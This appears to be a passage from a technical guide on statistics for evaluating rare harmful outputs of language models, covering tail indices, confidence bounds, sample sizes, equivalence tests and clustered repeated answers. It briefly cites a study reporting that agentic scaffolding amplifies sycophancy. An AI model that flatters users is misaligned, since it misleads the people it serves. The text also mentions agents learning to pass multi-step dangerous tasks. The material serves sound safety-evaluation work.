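Two models can have the same exceedance rate and the same CVaR but differ in how extreme their rarest responses get. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and tails, describes this with a number called the tail index, $\xi$. To estimate it, we choose a high threshold $u$, keep only the scores above it, and subtract $u$ from each. Under broad conditions, as the threshold rises, the distribution of these excesses approaches a generalized Pareto distribution, for which the share of excesses larger than $y$ is

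$$\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale $\sigma$ stretches the curve and $\xi$ sets its shape. If $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$ and the tail shrinks exponentially. If $\xi$ is positive, the tail is heavy and shrinks much more slowly. If $\xi$ is negative, no excess can be larger than $-\sigma/\xi$.

Suppose one model's excesses have $\xi=0$ and $\sigma=1$, and another's have $\xi=0.5$ and $\sigma=0.5$. Both average 1 point above the threshold, but 0.8% of the second model's excesses are larger than 10 points, about 180 times the first model's 0.005%. If evaluators could estimate $\xi$ reliably, they would have information that CVaR doesn't provide, and they could try to forecast responses worse than any they had seen.

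### Zhou's test of the tail index

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) tests whether the tail index adds anything to the mean and CVaR. Four open models (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo) each wrote one continuation for each of 30,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts. Detoxify, a classifier that outputs a probability of toxicity, scored the continuations. Before the full runs, Zhou fixed five checks that any pair of models had to pass. The checks on the mean and CVaR were equivalence tests, which require evidence that a difference is small.

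| Check | Requirement | What it excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Same mean | 95% interval for the difference within ±0.10 | Three of the six pairs |
| Same CVaR for the worst tenth | 95% interval for the difference within ±0.20 | Five of the six pairs, including those three |
| Sample size | At least 500 scores above the threshold for each model | A false difference in a small pilot |
| Fit | The generalized Pareto curve fits (Anderson–Darling p above 0.05) | False heavy tails |
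| Stability | The index changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentiles | A difference that met the other requirements at only one threshold |

A pair that passed all five would count as different in tail shape if the two indices differed by more than 0.10 and their 95% intervals did not overlap. No pair met all these conditions.

The pilot's small sample gave a misleadingly large difference. The pilot compared Qwen with and without random noise in its input, using 2,000 prompts for each version. The threshold was the 95% quantile, so only 100 scores per version were above it. The estimated index was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with it, a difference of 0.28, and the curve fitted both sets of scores well. With 30,000 prompts each, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009. Even the pilot's own data gave little evidence of a difference, because the intervals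 overlapped heavily and 0.28 is only about one standard error with so few scores.

The heavy tails were also false, because Detoxify scores run from 0 to 1, and scores with an upper limit cannot have a heavy tail. The four models had indices between 0.9 and 1.2, which would mean very heavy tails, but the curve failed to fit three of them. With the threshold at the 99% quantile, Mistral-Nemo's index dropped to −1.01 because many of its highest scores were bunched just below 1. Zhou then converted each score $s$ to $\log(s/(1-s))$, which has no upper limit. At the same 99% threshold, the curve fitted the converted scores of all four models, with indices between −0.18 and 0.00, which means light tails.

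Zhou calls these the true tail shapes, but a tail index always depends on the scale used. If the log-odds have an exponential tail, the odds themselves, $s/(1-s)$, have a heavy tail. Neither scale measures how much harm a toxic sentence does.

Even after the conversion, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B seemed to differ by 0.139 with the threshold at the 97% quantile, and their intervals did not overlap. No pair of models met the requirements at the 95%, 96%, 98% or 99% quantiles. An analyst who tried several thresholds and reported the best one would have published the difference at 97%.

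### How many responses a tail index needs

For two models with the same number of scores above the threshold, $n_{\text{exc}}$, the number needed to detect a difference $\Delta\xi$ is at least

$$n_{\text{exc}} \ge \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2(1+\bar\xi)^2}{(\Delta\xi)^2},$$

where $\bar\xi$ is the typical index of the two models. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 and $z_\beta$ is 0.84. If $\bar\xi$ is about zero, the formula gives:

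| Difference in index | Scores above the threshold, per model | Prompts per model, threshold at the 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |
| 0.07 | 3,204 | 64,080 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 |

Heavier tails require more data. With an index near 0.9, as in the pilot, the numbers required are 3.6 times as large. Zhou's rule is also stricter than the test behind the formula. In simulations, it detected a true difference of 0.15 about 90% of the time with 1,500 scores above the threshold, but it detected a difference of exactly 0.10 at most about 46% of the time, however large the sample.

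The study itself falls short of these numbers. Its final comparison sets the threshold at the 99% quantile, which leaves about 300 scores per model, fewer than the 500 its own check requires. By the formula, 300 scores are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 or more. Detecting a difference of 0.10 at that threshold would take about 157,000 prompts per model. The only pair with equivalent means and CVaRs, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, differed by 0.095, just under the minimum of 0.10. Zhou therefore concludes that the study found no large enough difference in the one suitable pair, but does not claim that none exists.

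A second method scored the same responses by how improbable the text was under Qwen2.5-3B, one of the four models tested. It produced no comparison because the generalized Pareto curve did not fit any model's scores. The highest-scoring texts included pieces of computer code and website boilerplate, which have little in common with one another or with ordinary prose.

### What this means for simpler measures

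Zhou's negative result applies to comparing fitted tail indices, not to exceedance rates or CVaR, which describe the observed scores without assuming a curve. Zhou considers the CVaR-based method of Nitsure and colleagues the appropriate choice for this kind of data. But the study doesn't show that CVaR adds much to the mean. Mistral-Nemo differed from the other models on both measures. Two other pairs of models had equivalent means, but their CVaR estimates were too uncertain to establish either equivalence or a clear difference.

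Simpler measures share some of the tail index's weaknesses. An analyst can search for a favourable threshold or worst share as easily as a favourable quantile. Simpler measures also can't recover differences in severity that the classifier missed. Detoxify scored a fictional death threat, a football fan's rant and a quoted argument between passengers all above 0.995 and within 0.003 of one another. An evaluator couldn't identify the most harmful of the three from any statistic calculated from those scores.

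A tail index is rarely worth estimating on a ten-point scale. Model B's scores above 1 are all 10, so they have no spread to fit a curve to, and an exceedance rate of 1% at every threshold from 2 to 10 describes the tail completely.

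## How many samples does a claim about rare behaviour need?

Model B gave only ten severe responses, a rate of 1%, and a sample of 100 could easily include none. How many responses an evaluator needs depends on the claim. Showing that a rate is below 1% takes far fewer responses than showing that one model's rate is 1% and another's is 2%.

The calculations here again assume independent responses and a judge that makes no mistakes, so real evaluations often need larger samples than these.

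### When an evaluation finds no failures

If a model fails at a rate $p$, all $n$ responses pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, we set this probability to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. No failures in 300 responses gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, and no failures in 3,000 gives about 0.1%. An evaluator also needs about $3/p$ responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

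Drug-safety researchers have long used this rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. When a trial reports no adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

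*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to eight published AI test suites. The table gives the chance that a model with a given failure rate produces no failures. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest suite in the review has 2,100.

| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
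|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | about 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

A clean result on 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the true rate, and one on 2,100 prompts gives 0.14%. Kaur also asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. With 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is fairly strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, which is almost no evidence. These bounds apply only to prompts like those in the test, and Kaur points out that a model could pass every test prompt and still fail on most of what its users ask.

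An upper bound on the failure rate per response is also much less reassuring when someone can try many times. After 300 clean responses, the failure rate could still be 1%, and at that rate 100 attempts would probably produce at least one failure. To show that 100 attempts have at most about a 1% chance of producing any failure, an evaluator would need a bound of 0.01% per response, which requires about 30,000 clean responses.

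When a dangerous task has several steps, the calculation also depends on whether a failure sends the AI agent back to the beginning. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers evaluations that test the agent separately on each step. Suppose a task has four steps and the agent fails all ten attempts at each one. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, we can be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts, each at a single step. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same test results justify that claim for only ten attempts. With a small probability $p$ of success at each step and $B$ attempts, the chance of finishing is roughly $Bp^4$ if the agent has to start over and $(Bp)^4/24$ if it keeps its progress, so the chance grows much faster with $B$ when progress is kept.

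These results assume that the agent's chance of success at a step is never higher in real use than in the test, whatever has happened before. The test does not check this assumption, and an agent that learns from its failed attempts could violate it.

### Intervals for a failure rate

When an evaluation does find failures, a confidence interval gives the range of rates that fit the data. The Clopper–Pearson interval calculates this range from exact binomial probabilities. For $k$ failures in $n$ responses, its lower end $p_L$ and upper end $p_U$ satisfy

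$$P(X \ge k \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le k \mid p_U) = 0.025,$$

where $X$ is the number of failures in a new sample of the same size. For model B's ten severe responses, the 95% interval runs from 0.48% to 1.83%. If there are no failures, the lower end is zero and the upper end is about $3.7/n$. This is higher than $3/n$ because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

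Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, use a one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound to put an upper bound on the probability that a model reveals information it was supposed to have forgotten. The method is less useful for proving that a rare harm is possible. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the lower bound often stays at zero, because finding even one harmful response can take an enormous number of samples.

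A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution, which describes what the evaluator believes about the rate before seeing any data. With a Beta($a$, $b$) prior, the distribution after $k$ failures in $n$ responses is Beta($a+k$, $b+n-k$), and the interval covers its middle 95%. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of being in that range. A 95% confidence interval, by contrast, is calculated by a method whose intervals contain the true rate in at least 95% of repeated evaluations.

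The prior matters most when failures are few. After 300 clean responses, a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), gives a 95% upper bound of 0.99% on the failure rate, almost the same as the 1% given by the rule of three. A Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1, lowers the bound to 0.64%.

In *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior to study how reliably GPT-4o mini refuses 100 harmful requests. The model refused 98 of them at temperature zero. After sampling 50 responses to each request, they estimated that its refusal rate was above 95% for only about 94 of the requests. Ten samples per request would have left much more doubt, because with this prior, ten refusals out of ten still leave a 30% probability that the true refusal rate is below 95%, while 50 out of 50 leave about 2%.

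### Where the normal approximation fails

Many published error bars use a simpler formula, which assumes that the estimated rate $\hat p$ follows a bell curve:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies using the bell curve for large samples.) They drew the models' true success rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right or every one wrong, the interval shrinks to a single point, which wrongly implies certainty. Bootstrap intervals have the same problem, because resampling identical results always gives the same result.

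The formula does much worse for rare failures. If the true rate is 1% and an evaluator samples 100 responses, the interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time, mainly because 37% of such samples have no failures.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval also uses a bell curve, but it calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed rate. The table compares the methods on the severe responses of models A and B.

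| Method | Model B: 10 in 1,000 | Model A: 0 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.38% to 1.62% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0.54% to 1.83% | 0% to 0.38% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.48% to 1.83% | 0% to 0.37% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.55% to 1.83% | 0.003% to 0.37% |

Bowyer and colleagues consider the Clopper–Pearson interval too wide. In a safety claim, however, an interval that is slightly too wide is usually less serious than one that is too narrow, and the three better methods give nearly the same upper limit here.

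### Comparing two failure rates

Comparing two models takes more data than putting an upper bound on one, because both rates are uncertain. To detect a difference between rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, an evaluator needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

responses per condition. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

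| Rates to tell apart | Responses per condition | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 | 20 and 39 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 | 23 and 46 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 | 24 and 47 |

Each row needs about ten times as many responses as the one above it, but the expected number of failures barely changes. Detecting a doubling takes roughly 60 to 70 failures in total, however rare they are. The number of failures is therefore a better guide to the strength of a comparison than the number of responses.

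By the same formula, distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate takes about 4,670 responses per model. In Kaur's simulations of that comparison, AdvBench had 23% power and the largest of the eight suites had 59%. But a model with a 1% failure rate has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a failure. A test suite can therefore be large enough to put a useful upper limit on one model's failure rate but much too small to show that a new model has halved it.

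*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends choosing the smallest difference that would change a decision, then calculating the sample size needed to detect it. If the budget fixes the sample size, the evaluator can solve the sample-size formula for the smallest difference the test could reliably detect. With 1,000 responses per model and a rate of 1% for the old model, the new model's rate would have to be about 2.7% for the test to reliably detect the increase.

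### Severe responses from models A and B

The sample-size formula relies on the normal approximation, so it is unreliable when one model has no failures. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation. With the total number of severe responses fixed, it calculates exactly what the permutation test on that number estimates by random shuffling. For models A and B, the two-sided p-value is

$$2\binom{1000}{10}\Big/\binom{2000}{10} \approx 0.002.$$

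Fisher's test is conservative, so it tends to miss some real differences in small samples.

Suppose the evaluator had taken only 100 responses from each model, with the same true rates as in the example. Model B would produce no severe responses 37% of the time, one 37% of the time, two 18% of the time and three or more 8% of the time. If model A produced none, model B would have to produce at least six for Fisher's test to give a p-value below 0.05, and the chance of that is about 0.05%. If it did happen, the evaluator would estimate model B's severe rate at 6% or more, at least six times its true value.

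The same 100 responses per model would often be enough to detect model A's mildly bad responses. On average, nine of model A's responses and one of model B's would score above 1, and Fisher's test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.02. Across repeated samples of this size, the test would find model A significantly worse about two thirds of the time. An evaluator with this little data would therefore probably conclude that model B is safer, and would have almost no chance of showing that only model B produces severe harm.

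If model A never gives severe responses and model B gives them 1% of the time, detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 800 responses per model. With the 1,000 per model in the example, power is about 93%.

### Error across the whole distribution

The intervals above apply to one severity threshold, which the evaluator has to choose in advance. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality covers every threshold at once. If $F$ is the true cumulative distribution and $\hat F_n$ the one observed in $n$ responses, then

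$$P\left(\max_s |\hat F_n(s)-F(s)| > \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved a version of this in 1956 without specifying the constant in front. Massart (1990), in *The Tight Constant in the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality*, proved that the constant can be 2 and that no smaller number works in general. Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}},$$

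which is 0.043 for 1,000 responses. With 95% confidence, the true curve is within 4.3 percentage points of the observed one at every score, whatever its shape.

The band is accurate enough to describe the bulk of a distribution but not a 1% tail. The share of responses scoring 3 or more could be as high as 4.3% for model A and 5.3% for model B, so the band can't separate the two models. Narrowing the band to half a percentage point would take about 74,000 responses.

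Part of the problem is that the band has the same width everywhere, although random error is smaller in the tails. With 1,000 responses, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points for a share of 50% and 0.3 points for a share of 1%. *On a variance dependent Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality* (Bartl and Mendelson, 2023) proves a version of the inequality in which the permitted error shrinks towards the tails.

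Evaluators can also get a tighter bound by checking fewer thresholds. Scholten and colleagues use a one-sided form of the inequality for scores that can take any value from 0 to 1. If none of 1,000 responses reaches a given score, their formula gives an upper bound of 3.9% on the share of the model's responses that would reach it. For a single threshold chosen in advance, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound is 0.30%. A ten-point scale has only nine thresholds, so an evaluator could divide the 5% chance of error equally among nine Clopper–Pearson bounds, which would give an upper bound of 0.52%.

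Even with better bounds, a small absolute error can be large compared with the rate of a rare behaviour. Estimating a rate to within a tenth of its value takes about 400 responses if the rate is 50% (a margin of five percentage points either way), but about 38,000 if it is 1%. Estimating the shape of the tail can take even more.

### Testing whether two models are the same

A non-significant result is not evidence that two models behave alike. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports one analysis with a correlation of −0.16 across six models and a p-value of 0.77. The 95% interval ran from about −0.85 to 0.70, so the data were consistent with a strong relationship in either direction. The paper correctly calls the result inconclusive and calculates that reliably detecting a correlation of 0.5 would take about 29 models.

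In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the two models' rates differ by at least a margin $\delta$, which the evaluator chooses before collecting data. The evaluator treats the models as equivalent only after rejecting that hypothesis, which requires a 90% confidence interval for the difference to fall entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

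If two models each give one severe response in 100, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 1, as it would if each gave ten in 1,000. But an interval for the difference between their rates, calculated from the two models' Wilson intervals, is about ±3.4 percentage points in the smaller study and ±0.8 points in the larger one. With an equivalence margin of one point, only the larger study shows that the rates are equivalent.

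If both models have the same true rate $p$, 80% power takes about

$$n = \frac{(1.645+1.28)^2 \cdot 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

responses per model. At a rate of 1%, this is about 1,700 for a margin of one percentage point and 6,800 for half a point. A developer who only needs to show that a new model is not worse by more than the margin can use a one-sided version, called a non-inferiority test. With a margin of half a point, it takes about 4,900.

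The margin has to suit the failure rate. If the old model fails 0.1% of the time, a margin of one percentage point would allow a new model that fails ten times as often to count as equivalent. A very narrow margin can require far more samples than a study has. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller that aimed to show that liver problems were at most 1.05 times as common in patients taking the drug as in other patients. At the assumed rate of 0.5%, the 1,250 patients taking the drug would have had only about six cases. The stated power of 80% looks far too high, because six cases are too few to rule out a 5% increase.

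An equivalence test also applies only to the measure it uses. The 90% interval for the difference between the mean scores of models A and B is about ±0.05 points, so an evaluator with a margin of 0.1 points would declare them equivalent. But the interval for the difference in their rates of severe responses is about 0.5 to 1.7 percentage points, so the same evaluator would conclude that model B is worse.

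## How should repeated answers to the same prompt be counted?

The sample sizes so far assume that all responses are independent. Suppose instead that the 1,000 responses from each of models A and B are ten answers to each of 100 prompts. The distribution of scores is the same whether model B's ten severe responses all come from one prompt or from ten different prompts. But if they all come from one prompt, the evaluator has found only one prompt in 100 that produced severe responses, and the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of such prompts runs from 0.03% to 5.4%. For ten severe responses among 1,000 independent ones, the interval was 0.48% to 1.83%.

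### The design effect

Fifty answers to one prompt give a good estimate of how a model responds to that prompt, but little information about how it responds to others. How little depends on the intraclass correlation $\rho$, which is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts:

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_x(\operatorname{E}[S|x])}{\operatorname{Var}(S)}.$$

It is also the correlation between two answers to the same prompt. It is 0 if every prompt has the same average score, and 1 if each prompt always gets the same score but the prompts differ. With $N$ prompts and $k$ answers to each, the variance of the overall mean is

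$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(S)}{Nk}\,\bigl[1+(k-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect, a term from survey research, where people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives it for yes/no outcomes by summing the variances of the responses and the covariance of every pair. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

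For 100 prompts with 50 answers each and a correlation of 0.3 between answers to the same prompt, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7. The 5,000 responses are therefore equivalent to about 318 independent ones, and the true standard error is about four times what a formula for independent data would give. Ten answers per prompt would give an effective sample size of about 270, and no number of answers to these 100 prompts could raise it above $N/\rho$, or about 333.

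Correlations of this size occur in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models mention people by name, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. Repeated ratings by a judge can be even more alike. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item on one dataset carried as much information as one to two independent ratings.

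The correlation between answers to the same prompt also depends on what the evaluator counts. Mildly bad responses might occur occasionally on any prompt, while severe ones come from only a few. A design effect calculated for the mean score is therefore not valid for the rate of severe responses.

When an evaluation finds no failures, the evaluator cannot estimate the correlation at all, because there are no failures to show whether they cluster. Suppose none of the 5,000 answers was harmful. The upper bound on the harmful rate depends on the assumed correlation and on the method:

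| Assumption | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| All answers independent | 0.06% |
| Correlation of 0.3, with prompts' rates following a beta distribution | 0.39% |
| Correlation of 0.3, rule of three with 318 responses | 0.94% |
| Each prompt always gives the same result | 3.0% |

The two bounds for a correlation of 0.3 differ because the effective sample size is exact for the variance of a mean but approximate for other purposes. Kaur therefore advises against using the effective sample size in a Clopper–Pearson interval and recommends modelling the correlation directly, for example with a beta distribution.

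Kaur also cites a published result that mixes up prompts and responses. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal for four of 328 prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Because the four is a count of prompts, readers can use it to estimate the share of prompts that can fail (0.33% to 3.09%). They cannot work out the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

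### More answers or more prompts?

For a fixed number of responses, one answer per prompt gives the most precise estimate of the overall rate. Good prompts can be expensive to write, however. If a new prompt costs as much as $c$ answers, the most efficient number of answers per prompt is about

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-\rho)}{\rho}}.$$

With a correlation of 0.3 and a prompt that costs as much as ten answers, this is about five.

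Extra prompts are also the only way to find rare triggers. If 1% of possible prompts always produce a behaviour and the rest never do, a random set of 100 prompts contains no trigger 37% of the time, and sampling each prompt 50 times doesn't change that. With 500 prompts, the chance of including no trigger falls below 1%.

Extra answers help when the evaluator wants to estimate the rate for each prompt. If a prompt produces harmful responses 10% of the time, the standard error of that estimate is 13 percentage points with five answers and four points with 50.

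In 2024, Miller introduced much of this advice to language model evaluation and calculated how much repeated answers help. If questions' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation between answers to the same question is one third. Two answers per question then reduce the variance of the average score by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number can reduce it by more than two thirds. When the answer is a single token, the evaluator can get the full reduction without repeated sampling by reading the token's probability from the model.

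*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ways of dividing up a fixed number of model calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that added questions first and then new wordings of the prompt. The plan came from a small pilot study that estimated how much each source contributed to the variance.

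On 141 responses from a safety benchmark, the choice of judge was the largest source of variance, accounting for 43.8%. Asking the same judge again hardly helped, because random variation between its repeated verdicts contributed less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings of their instructions cut the standard error by 49% and took nine times as many calls. Adding two more wordings and making each call eight times cut it by only another 5% and took 120 times the original number of calls. In Messing's safety and political ideology data, standard errors that ignored these sources of variance were 53% to 70% too small.

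### Comparing models on the same prompts

When two models answer the same prompts, the evaluator can subtract one model's average score from the other's on each prompt and analyse the differences. If $d_i$ is the difference on prompt $i$ and $\bar d$ is the average difference, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(d_i-\bar d)^2}.$$

The subtraction removes whatever makes a prompt risky for both models. Suppose that each model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.3 within prompts, and that the two models' average scores on each prompt have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. With 100 prompts per model, the standard error of the difference is:

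| Answers per prompt | Different prompts for each model | Same prompts for both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Pairing helps only a little when there is only one answer per prompt, because most of the noise comes from sampling the answers. Repeated answers reduce that noise, and pairing removes most of what is left.

Wang found the same pattern across more than 100,000 pairs of models. On the HumanEval coding test, a p-value below 0.05 requires a difference of 11 percentage points. Either averaging over repeated answers or pairing lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

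Wang recommends collecting repeated answers, while Messing found that they added little on MMLU. The two results are compatible because they concern different measurements. Messing was estimating average scores, for which differences between questions were the main source of error. Wang was comparing models on the same questions, which removes much of that error. However, Wang's data all come from tests with correct answers, and the main source of noise can change with the temperature. On one coding test, it was variation between answers to the same question at a temperature of 0.8, and variation between questions at 0.2.

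Dividing by the design effect is a mistake when models share prompts. *Who Gets Named*, which compared four models on the same prompts, points out that the correction would go in the wrong direction because sharing prompts makes the comparison more precise.

### Clustered errors and resampling

If a single model gives the same number of answers to each prompt, an evaluator can average each prompt's scores and treat the averages as the data. The standard error computed from these averages is a clustered standard error, and it needs no separate estimate of $\rho$. Miller gives a general formula that also covers groups of different sizes, such as questions about the same passage. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Paraphrases of one question also form a group, so Kaplan resamples whole questions, each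 with its six paraphrases, in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

A cluster bootstrap draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the answers to each one, recalculates the result, and repeats this many times. A hierarchical bootstrap also redraws the answers within each chosen prompt. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, compared the two on simulated data with several texts per person, the same structure as several answers per prompt. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, 95% intervals contained the true value 91.7% of the time with the cluster bootstrap and 94.7% with the hierarchical one. With about three texts each, the hierarchical intervals were slightly too wide. These simulations used a success rate of 90%, so they don't show how well either method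 works for a 1% failure rate.

In a paired permutation test, the evaluator swaps the two models' complete sets of answers on randomly chosen prompts. Suppose models A and B answered the same 100 prompts, only B gave severe responses, ten in all, and the statistic is the difference in the number of severe responses. If the ten responses came from ten different prompts, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002. If all ten came from one prompt, the p-value is 1. The severe responses must come from at least six prompts for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

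*Who Gets Named* instead shuffles individual answers within each prompt. If all ten of model B's answers to one prompt are severe and none of model A's are, this method gives a p-value of about 0.00001, which is strong evidence that the models behave differently on that prompt. But the p-value of 1 is also correct, because one prompt provides no evidence of how the models would compare on a new set of prompts. The evaluator has to decide whether the comparison is about the prompts tested or about new ones.

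*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that implements several of these methods. The library includes a cluster bootstrap, paired permutation tests and power calculations. Chandrahas used it to reanalyse the MMLU scores of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant. Only the total scores were public, so the analysis could not use pairing, which might have separated more of the models. Chandrahas also attributes Miller's threefold increase in standard errors to repeated answers, but the increase came from questions that shared a passage.

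### From means to quantiles and distribution tests

An exceedance rate is the mean of ones and zeros, so clustered standard errors and paired tests apply to it directly. For example, to compare rates of severe responses with evalci's paired tests, the evaluator first converts each score of at least 8 to 1 and all other scores to 0.

An evaluator can get an interval for a quantile by calculating a clustered interval for the share of responses at or below each score. The 95% interval for the 99% quantile is the set of scores whose 95% clustered intervals include 99%. A cluster bootstrap also works for many other measures, including CVaR and the Wasserstein distance, because the evaluator can recalculate them on each set of resampled prompts. When two models are compared on the same prompts, the resampling has to keep both models' answers to each prompt together.

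The bootstrap is unreliable when the tail depends on very few prompts. If all of model B's severe responses come from one of 100 prompts, 37% of the resamples leave that prompt out. The bootstrap interval for the severe rate runs from 0% to 3%, while the Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of bad prompts extends to 5.4%.

Tests on whole distributions must also account for repeated answers. The usual Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold, 0.061 for 1,000 responses per model, assumes independent responses. If each model instead gives ten answers to each of its own 100 prompts, and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 270 and the threshold rises to roughly 0.12. The gap of 0.08 between models A and B would then no longer be significant. Repeatedly shuffling whole prompts between the models and recalculating the gap gives a more reliable p-value. If the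 models share prompts, the shuffle should instead swap all their answers to randomly chosen prompts. The same procedure works for Mann–Whitney, Anderson–Darling and MMD.

Prompts with more answers have more influence on the pooled distribution. Weighting each answer by $1/k_i$, where $k_i$ is the number of answers to its prompt, makes all prompts count equally.

### Hierarchical models

An evaluator with only a few answers per prompt can estimate the prompts' rates together instead of separately. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a method and free software from the UK AI Security Institute for doing this. In a simple version for harmful responses, prompt $i$ has its own rate $\theta_i$, and all the rates come from one population distribution:

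$$y_i \sim \text{Binomial}(k_i, \theta_i), \qquad \theta_i \sim \text{Beta}(a, b),$$

where $y_i$ is the number of harmful responses among $k_i$ answers. The data from all the prompts determine which values of $a$ and $b$ are plausible. For given values, the estimate for prompt $i$ is

$$\frac{a+y_i}{a+b+k_i}.$$

This is partial pooling, a compromise between the prompt's own results and the population average $a/(a+b)$. The fewer answers a prompt has, the more its estimated rate moves towards the average. A prompt with no harmful responses in five attempts therefore gets a small positive estimated rate instead of zero.

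Luettgau and colleagues applied this kind of model to GAIA, a test of AI agents with 165 tasks and about ten attempts at each. On most tasks, the agents either succeeded every time or failed every time. A model that drew each task's success rate from a beta distribution fitted these results better than an ordinary binomial model without separate task rates. A beta distribution suits such data because it can put most of its weight near 0 and 1.

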